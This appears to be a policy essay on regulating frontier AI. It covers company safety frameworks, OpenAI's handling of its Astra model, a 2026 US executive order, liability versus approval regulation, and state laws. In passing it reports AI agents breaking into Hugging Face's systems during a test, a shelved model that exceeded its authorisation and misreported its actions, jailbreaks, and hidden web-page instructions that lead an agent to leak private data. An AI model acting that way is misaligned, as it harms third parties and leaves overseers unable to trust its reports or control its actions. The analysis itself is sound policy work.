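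The promise had always been weaker than many people believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and some people lost trust in the company when it dropped the promise.

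Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a model that could replace its entire research staff or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

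In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think that openness about real constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They add that the company still largely evaluates itself, and that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. This last point seems right, because Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is also an argument for a legal threshold that binds its rivals.

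### When test results changed decisions

Even without legal force, the frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. The protections affected how people could use the model but did not prevent its release.

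A more serious case came in August 2026, when OpenAI tested Astra, a model it was developing, for a few days and concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company isolated its test environments, monitored Astra's reasoning and actions, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements.

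OpenAI had to work out much of this at short notice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. The response also required a lot of computing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

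The same post describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI attributes the slowdown both to the test evidence about Astra and to a recent incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI's most drastic step therefore depended partly on what its models had already done.

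OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a malicious file. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

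OpenAI released Astra two days later, on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also had other layers of protection. Reaching the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework delayed the release by weeks and added many controls, but did not stop it.

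On September 28, OpenAI shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorisation, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Testing before release can therefore stop a model that is no more capable than the one already on sale, but a threshold based only on capability would have let this one through.

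Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but worries that a company made the decision. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and developers that are behind have strong incentives to ignore similar warnings. Jackson also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on the version that OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although OpenAI's own tests had found it to be the company's best-behaved model yet.

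Anthropic made the next such decision in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the company's next model, and a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown.

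Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its promise to do so, which supports its claim that it did not need the promise to act cautiously. But the company itself chose the standard and the length of the delay, and a competitor in the same position could have chosen to carry on.

### The American order of 2026

The US government adopted a capability threshold on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order relies on tests of hacking ability alone, whereas Biden's 2023 order counted the computing operations used to train a model. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what level makes an AI model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes this determination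 after consulting other officials.

A designation under the order does not oblige the developer to do anything. Agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model qualifies. The framework also lets developers give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government can help to choose. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

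The purpose is to give defenders a head start. The government would see a dangerous model first, followed by trusted partners such as critical infrastructure operators, and then presumably the public. The order also treats powerful hacking models as useful tools as well as hazards. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

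This approach depends on companies taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing funds. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also become targets for attackers.

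Critics also object to the secrecy. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, who argued that designation is not voluntary because the NSA decides using a benchmark that "you can't see or contest". A company can decline to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the label. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Tech Policy Press also criticises combining a classified benchmark with a final decision by the NSA director.

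The administration's stated reasons are mostly for making the design voluntary. The order attributes America's lead in AI to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but says that advanced capabilities raise new national security issues. The administration promises to work with industry on these issues so that "the best and most secure technology" reaches users quickly.

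The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified, but a public test of hacking ability could teach attackers useful techniques, and developers could train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI's difficulty with Astra's perfect score illustrates the second problem. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the pass mark. Medical schools keep their exam questions confidential and still tell students what score they need. The government could similarly publish a description of the abilities that make a model "covered", as OpenAI does for its Critical level, and let developers appeal.

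Developers have reason to care what the government concludes about their models, even when a label carries no legal duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

### Making the developer prove safety

Under both the company frameworks and the order, a model can go on sale unless somebody finds a reason to hold it back. Approval regulation reverses this default, and the standard example is the licensing of medicines. A 1938 law required American drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but let them start selling after a set period if the Food and Drug Administration did not object. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for the agency's approval and show that a drug is both safe and effective.

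What a rule requires to be proved matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If the rule requires proof that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it as it is. If safeguards apply whenever testers cannot rule out the danger, as they did at Anthropic in 2025, the developer can release the model with protections. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, the developer cannot release it yet.

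The main argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know most about their models and can best afford to test them. A developer that needs approval also has to look for dangers it might otherwise prefer not to know about, because unanswered questions count against it. It would still have a reason to present the evidence favourably, so the regulator would need staff who could check that evidence. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, and argues that without this the public has to rely on the good intentions of companies with every reason to be reckless.

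Some developers have accepted part of this reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI would apply the requirement during training, an earlier stage than drug approval, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside has used it. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are good enough.

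The comparison with medicines has limits. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and doses, and the drug can be tested on patients who have those conditions. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so it is hard to say what its developer would have to prove it safe for. Drug trials often take years, whereas Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for a harmful product they approved than for a useful one they delayed. Delaying hacking models could do harm, since it also keeps them from people who would use them to find and fix flaws.

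Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is also much harder than showing that it has one. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity nobody has seen before. A regulator who demanded proof of safety today would have to approve very little or accept much weaker arguments than aircraft manufacturers have to make.

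## The case for waiting until harm has been shown

Many people think regulators should have to show evidence of danger before governments write new laws. Much of their case dates from the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. No publicly available model at the time was large enough for the bill to cover it.

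The policy analyst Dean Ball called the bill premature. Ball (2024) argued in *The Timing of AI Regulation* that legislators did not yet know which risks future models would pose and were "stabbing in the dark". If they waited for evidence, they could aim the law at the most likely dangers. Evidence would also push Congress to act, and Ball thought the federal government was better suited to regulate AI than California. Progress in AI might also stall, as it had after earlier waves of excitement, and then the law would impose costs for nothing. Ball expected many other promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want legislators to get used to regulating them on speculation.

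In the essay, Ball proposes that legislators wait until the potential for catastrophe is "more clearly demonstrated", which a test could do without a disaster. Supporters of capability thresholds hold a similar position, but they would write the law in advance and have a worrying test result trigger it, while Ball would write the law after the result.

Laws written early also tend to assume the technology of the day. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, reports Ball's view that compute thresholds will age poorly, and reasoning models such as o1 had begun to confirm this in 2024. Bad rules can also be hard to remove, and Ball's big concern is that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American safety rules almost entirely stifled it, although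 it has proved much safer than coal or gas.

AI rules have not been especially hard to undo so far. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, though an executive order is much easier to revoke than a statute. The EU postponed most of its high-risk rules before they applied, but it did not repeal them.

### Would governments act in time?

Critics of Ball's position fear that the evidence will arrive too late. Ball replies that they must believe three things at once: models will leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, nobody will control the dangerous ones, and policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

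Ball found the leap the easiest to believe, particularly for hacking, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the attacker's skill. Loss of control seemed less likely, because a company would have to spend billions of dollars on a catastrophic model and then give it away, or fail to notice criminals using it, or copy a rival's dangerous model and publish the copy. A hostile government might build its own, but a California statute would not stop it. Indifference seemed the least likely. Ball points out that the federal government took radical control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic, and that the Defense Production Act would let it seize a laboratory's computers.

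A critic can accept nearly all of this and still worry that a government that takes the harm seriously will act too late. Officials acted within weeks in 2020, but the virus was already spreading. Their measures were also sweeping, and Ball writes that the federal government "tends to lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. That tendency makes a response likely, but it gives little reason to expect the carefully tailored law that waiting is supposed to produce.

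Ball has since qualified the argument. After five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Ball still held that "imposing speculation on millions requires considerably more certainty" than a private bet, as the interview summary puts it. But Ball made exceptions for well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break encryption, and for specific technical defences in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Ball also supported transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which would help in almost any future. In a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, moderated by Shapira, Ball opposed drug-style approval for AI and doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to help overthrow the government.

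In the 2024 essay, Ball conceded that radically new capabilities might call for a new policy regime, but postponed the question. Ball returned to it in February 2026 in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, asking what policymakers should do about AI systems that help build their successors. In June, OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. Ball's later writing should be read with that interest in mind, though the job cannot explain an argument made two years earlier.

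By November 2026, AI systems had found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expected other dangerous abilities to follow, each with its own urgent response, and predicted that much AI policy would be made "amid this clamor". Legislators are starting to get the evidence Ball wanted them to wait for, but under conditions that make careful drafting harder.

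### Resilience, and rules for uses

Others who want to wait place more emphasis on how little anyone can predict. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this camp's main statements, though it disagrees with them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, explaining that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado would keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

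In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to learn from experience. They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, rather than try to keep powerful models in a few hands. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords, but an email filter can block phishing emails whoever or whatever wrote them.

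Resilience has an advantage over every threshold because a well-patched hospital network is safer even from models that regulators missed, including foreign ones. But the flaws that AI systems found in 2026 help defenders only if defenders can fix them before attackers find them too. OpenAI gave defenders some time to do this by at first limiting the use of Astra for advanced security work to a small group. In this case, resilience depended on the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor hoped it would replace.

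A related position is that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than models. During the SB 1047 debate, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, arguing that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining only its motor. Medical regulators already know what a good diagnosis looks like, and a ban on discrimination in hiring applies to any model an employer chooses. Regulators can write such rules without predicting where the technology is going, and much of the EU AI Act regulates AI by use.

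Rules about uses work best when an identifiable organisation uses a model for an identifiable purpose. They work less well against criminals, who won't apply for approval before asking a model for help with a cyberattack. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a system that evaluates job candidates, whose risk comes from its purpose, with the general-purpose model underneath it, which may be dangerous whatever its developer intended and possibly before anyone outside the company uses it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test.

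### Three responses to harm

Governments that wait still need some way to respond once harm has occurred. Courts can make the company pay, a regulator can recall or suspend the product, or legislators can pass a new law.

Liability law already applies to AI developers and requires no new institution. American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed common industry practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost, so the court held that the owner should have provided it. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer to a published safety standard that no law requires it to follow. The EU considered special liability rules for AI but abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

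Recall and suspension work faster, if legislators have created the power in advance. American regulators already had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX when one crashed in October 2018, but they let the others keep flying. A second crash convinced them, and they grounded the plane three days later, in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator could act just as quickly, except against copies that people had already downloaded.

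New statutes take the longest to pass and can change the most. Congress had been debating a stronger drug law for about four years when, in 1937, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A law requiring evidence of safety passed the next year. A stricter approval law followed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Ball's claim that evidence creates political will fits both cases. But thalidomide did most of its damage outside the United States. An American official reviewing the drug under the 1938 law had refused to approve it. Much of Americans' protection therefore came from a rule that applied before anyone had shown that this drug caused harm.

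### Shavell's comparison

Economists' standard method for choosing between lawsuits and regulation in advance comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

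A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts most of this into a model. A company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimise the total cost:

x + p(x) × h

The company pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can pay no more than its assets, *y*. Under liability alone it therefore minimises:

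x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

In an economic model of liability and regulation, a company takes the right amount of care if it is certain to be sued for the harm it causes and can pay in full. Otherwise it takes too little. A regulator can require care directly, but in the model it cannot tell one company's risk from another's, so it has to set a single standard that is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

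In Shavell's numerical example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator acts alone, the best uniform standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care.

| Company's assets | Chance of being sued | Better policy on its own | Best required spending when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
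| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Using both regulation and liability is generally best. The regulator can set a lower minimum, because companies that pose larger risks will do more than the minimum to avoid being sued. Shavell observes that the law often combines the two already, since a company that has obeyed every regulation can usually still be sued. But in the bottom row, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

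A frontier developer knows its own model best, which favours liability under Shavell's model. But this advantage is limited, because developers are often unsure what their models can do, and an intelligence agency may know more than they do about who is planning attacks. Shavell's model favours regulation when the regulator knows of a danger that companies underestimate. It also favours regulation when companies pose similar risks, and the few frontier developers are building broadly similar models.

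Lawsuits are likely after some AI harms and nearly impossible after others. A hospital whose records an AI agent deleted knows whom to sue. After a cyberattack, investigators may never learn whether the attackers used an AI model, or which one. Weil adds that nobody could sue over the general damage from AI misinformation or election interference.

Liability costs less to administer than inspection, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors must also check companies that would never have hurt anybody. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore examine behaviour in more detail. This advantage matters a great deal for the many thousands of businesses that use AI in ordinary ways, but much less for the handful of frontier developers, whom a regulator could supervise at a tiny cost compared with the harm at stake.

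### When the company cannot pay

Liability is weakest when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it stands to lose only $100 million.

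Suppose that an AI company worth $50 billion could cause an accident costing $500 billion. Its owners can lose at most a tenth of that. The chance of the accident is 1%, and a $100 million precaution would cut it to 0.9%. Society would gain 0.1% of $500 billion, or $500 million, which is five times the cost of the precaution. The company would save only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. It also has no financial reason to pay for measures that would limit the damage to $100 billion, since a $100 billion loss would still ruin it.

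A company worth $1 trillion could in principle cover the whole loss. But market value is not cash, and investors would probably value the company at much less the day after such an accident.

The usual remedy is insurance, but companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium insuring losses they would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concedes that existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, are commercially uninsurable. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators at the amount of insurance available to the industry. This helps victims of an accident collect quickly but does nothing to reduce the risk.

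Ordinary negligence law can encourage precautions better than strict liability when a judgment could ruin the company. Under strict liability, the precaution only makes that judgment slightly less likely. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens. In the example, spending $100 million would free the company from a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million, so it would pay. This works only if courts know which precautions count as proper care, and for frontier AI nobody is sure. Courts also usually require victims to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury, which further weakens the incentive.

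### Weil's reply

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks liability can address even risks of harm too large for any company to pay for. He considers negligence law too narrow for this. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, an AI developer that ran the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal bypassed its model's safeguards to run an enormous scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, as courts do for harm from tigers and dynamite, so that developers pay even if they followed best practice. A developer could still afford to release a model whose benefits greatly exceed its expected harm.

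For harm too large for anyone to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. These would apply when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of something much worse. Weil imagines a system that runs a drug trial, struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do far more damage. The court would compensate the injured patients for their losses and add a sum for the catastrophe the system could have caused.

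Economists accept a similar argument for hidden wrongdoing. If a polluter is caught only one time in ten, fining it ten times the harm restores the right incentive. In Weil's version, companies pay for a catastrophe through the smaller accidents that come before it, so there have to be enough of them. The $50 billion company couldn't pay for $450 billion of the damage from its possible accident. If 1,000 smaller accidents occur for each catastrophe, courts need to add $450 million to each award, which the company can pay. With ten, they need to add $45 billion, nearly everything it owns. With five, they need to add $90 billion, more than the company has. Weil acknowledges this limit and doubts that punitive damages would do much about the most extreme risks if only ten smaller accidents occur per catastrophe.

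If the first harm is a catastrophe, a court could collect at most $50 billion, assuming courts still functioned, and there would have been no earlier case in which to add punitive damages. This does not quite refute the proposal, because the threat of punitive damages can change behaviour before any are awarded. A developer that expected a thousand small failures for every large one would have taken more care from the start, even if the large one happened to come first.

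The proposal fails when small failures are unlikely, which may be true of the worst cases. A deceptive model that waits before causing harm, which is Weil's own example, would give few warnings. A terrorist group that uses a model to develop a pathogen may also do no visible harm until it succeeds. Weil, one of the strongest advocates of liability, accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, society may need drug-style approval as a backstop. That would mean classifying models in advance where a first accident could be ruinous.

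*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that small harms that reliably indicate larger risks may be hard to find, and that occasional jury awards give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. The paper proposes that the government insure developers against otherwise uninsurable disasters and charge a premium based on the risk. If the premium equalled the expected loss, the company in the example would pay $5 billion for its 1% chance of a $500 billion accident. The $100 million precaution would then cut its premium by $500 million, so the company would take it.

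However, someone would have to estimate that 1% before any accident, which supporters of waiting consider impossible. Courts applying Weil's proposal would have to make a similar estimate, but they would have a real incident to examine.

### Does waiting for evidence prevent it from appearing?

Casper and colleagues object that if governments wait for evidence, they may never get it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and do not have to share it. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat after it began threatening users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put safety concerns in writing, because a victim's lawyer could later use an engineer's email in court. A system that relied on liability alone would therefore discourage companies from keeping the records it needs, much as New York's old rule gave dog owners little reason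 to learn about their dogs.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the EU had at least partial versions of all but one. The United States had only one, a government AI institute, and partial versions of two others had been proposed.

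They also argue that calls for more evidence have often delayed regulation, and quote a doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They report that five of the 17 people who signed a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had commercial affiliations that it did not disclose. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but the comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. By 1965 researchers had data showing that smoking had been killing people for decades, whereas in 2024 nobody had data on catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so people who asked for evidence were not denying evidence that already existed.

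Supporters of waiting can also reply that they never opposed this kind of rule. The 17 authors, led by Rishi Bommasani, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they too called for registration and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues mainly object that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in either. Ball supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Some evidence has also come out without any American law requiring it, such as OpenAI's account of Astra's hacking ability, although OpenAI decided what to publish.

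The remaining disagreement is about what process rules lead to. Independent assessments cost money, and the reports companies must file can later become the basis for restrictions or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this may happen, but answer that any new restrictions would follow because the information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their answer is convincing as long as the duties are light. A requirement to register a model clearly is light, but a requirement to wait for an outside assessor's report before releasing one would in effect be a substantive rule.

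A government that wants to wait for evidence, and to be sure of getting it, still has to do a little classifying in advance, because even a registration rule must specify which developers it covers before anyone knows which models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for this limited purpose, as do Casper and colleagues.

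## Regulating the developer, and laws that mix the approaches

A registration rule could also pick out companies by how much they spend on AI, without measuring any of their models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should mostly work this way. Ball wrote the paper with the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House. They mainly criticise the usual choice between regulating models and regulating their uses, but their argument applies equally to the choice between a model's nature and its record, because both are facts about the model and they think much of the danger comes from how the developer behaves.

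### Supervising AI companies like banks

American regulators approve drugs one at a time. That suits a product that stays the same, because pills already in the shops don't usually become riskier when their maker grows careless. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so American law largely regulates banks as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks. People keep inventing new attacks on widely used models, such as hiding instructions in a web page to trick an AI agent into revealing private information, so a model's safety depends on how well its developer watches for them.

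Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method because the developer guarded it badly, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A capable agent with no secret knowledge about pathogens could work with a much weaker model that has it. Hundreds of small models running in parallel might be as dangerous as one large one, but a compute threshold applied to each model separately would not cover them.

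Covering companies also avoids some difficult questions about counting compute. Whether to count fine-tuning and other later training matters more than it used to, because by 2025 industry observers thought this took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute. If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, legislators have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning while people use it, its training may never end. And if a large model finds a way to train its successors with less compute, they might fall below the threshold while being more powerful. Legislators can settle these questions, but each state might settle them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

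Ball and Ramakrishnan add that capability thresholds can discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, a problem that a law covering every large developer avoids. But the problem returns when particular safeguards depend on test results, as they do in the companies' own frameworks. Covering every large developer therefore helps most with duties they all share, such as regular reporting.

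### A line drawn in dollars

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models would count. A legislature could instead count spending on compute alone, or require a company to meet both tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

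Legislators can follow changes in companies' spending more easily than changes in how developers train models. A high threshold also exempts startups and lets a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on a few companies. But it is fairly lenient. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimated would cost about $70 million, and still spend far less than $1 billion in a year, even with a generous allowance for staff and experiments.

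Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible requirements for covered companies, from simple disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face, but don't say which should apply. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to its board, or bring in independent auditors before risky decisions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most practical suggestion is that a company report at regular intervals on any major new capability in any of its systems, including those it has not released. If it planned something especially risky between reports, it would report that too. A law that required a report on every new model would instead have to define "new", which is hard when developers keep adjusting and combining the models they have.

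### When somebody else has the dangerous model

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the manoeuvre would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

They take more seriously the objection that a company below the regulatory threshold may have the dangerous model. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published one that anyone could download. If abilities spread this way, models well behind the frontier could eventually help many people make biological weapons, and supervising the largest American companies would not prevent it.

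Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that developer-based regulation might then be inadequate, but argue it would still be necessary. The most advanced developers would continue to pose risks of their own, such as models that learn to deceive people during training, and somebody would have to investigate what the newest systems could do. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. A separate set of rules might work while only a few smaller companies had such models. Later, governments might have to restrict who could possess one, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They are more confident about investing in stronger defences for critical infrastructure.

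The reply works fairly well for small domestic companies. If a dangerous ability appears first at a company that spends heavily, as critical hacking ability appears to have done at OpenAI in 2026, supervisors can learn about it there and use the time before cheaper models catch up. The reply is much weaker for foreign developers. American officials can impose conditions on a foreign company that sells its services in the United States, but they have little power over one that publishes a model abroad. A compute threshold has the same problem. Liability does too, because an injured American would struggle to collect damages from such a company.

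### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that use criteria about both models and companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a similar hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. In their version, the rules would cover a company's wider activities once it trained one sufficiently large model.

California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises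 the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | Compute line | Who has the heavier duties | Main duties in advance | Incident reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same as California's | Within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
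| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers | A published framework, with a yearly independent audit | Required for significant safety incidents | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

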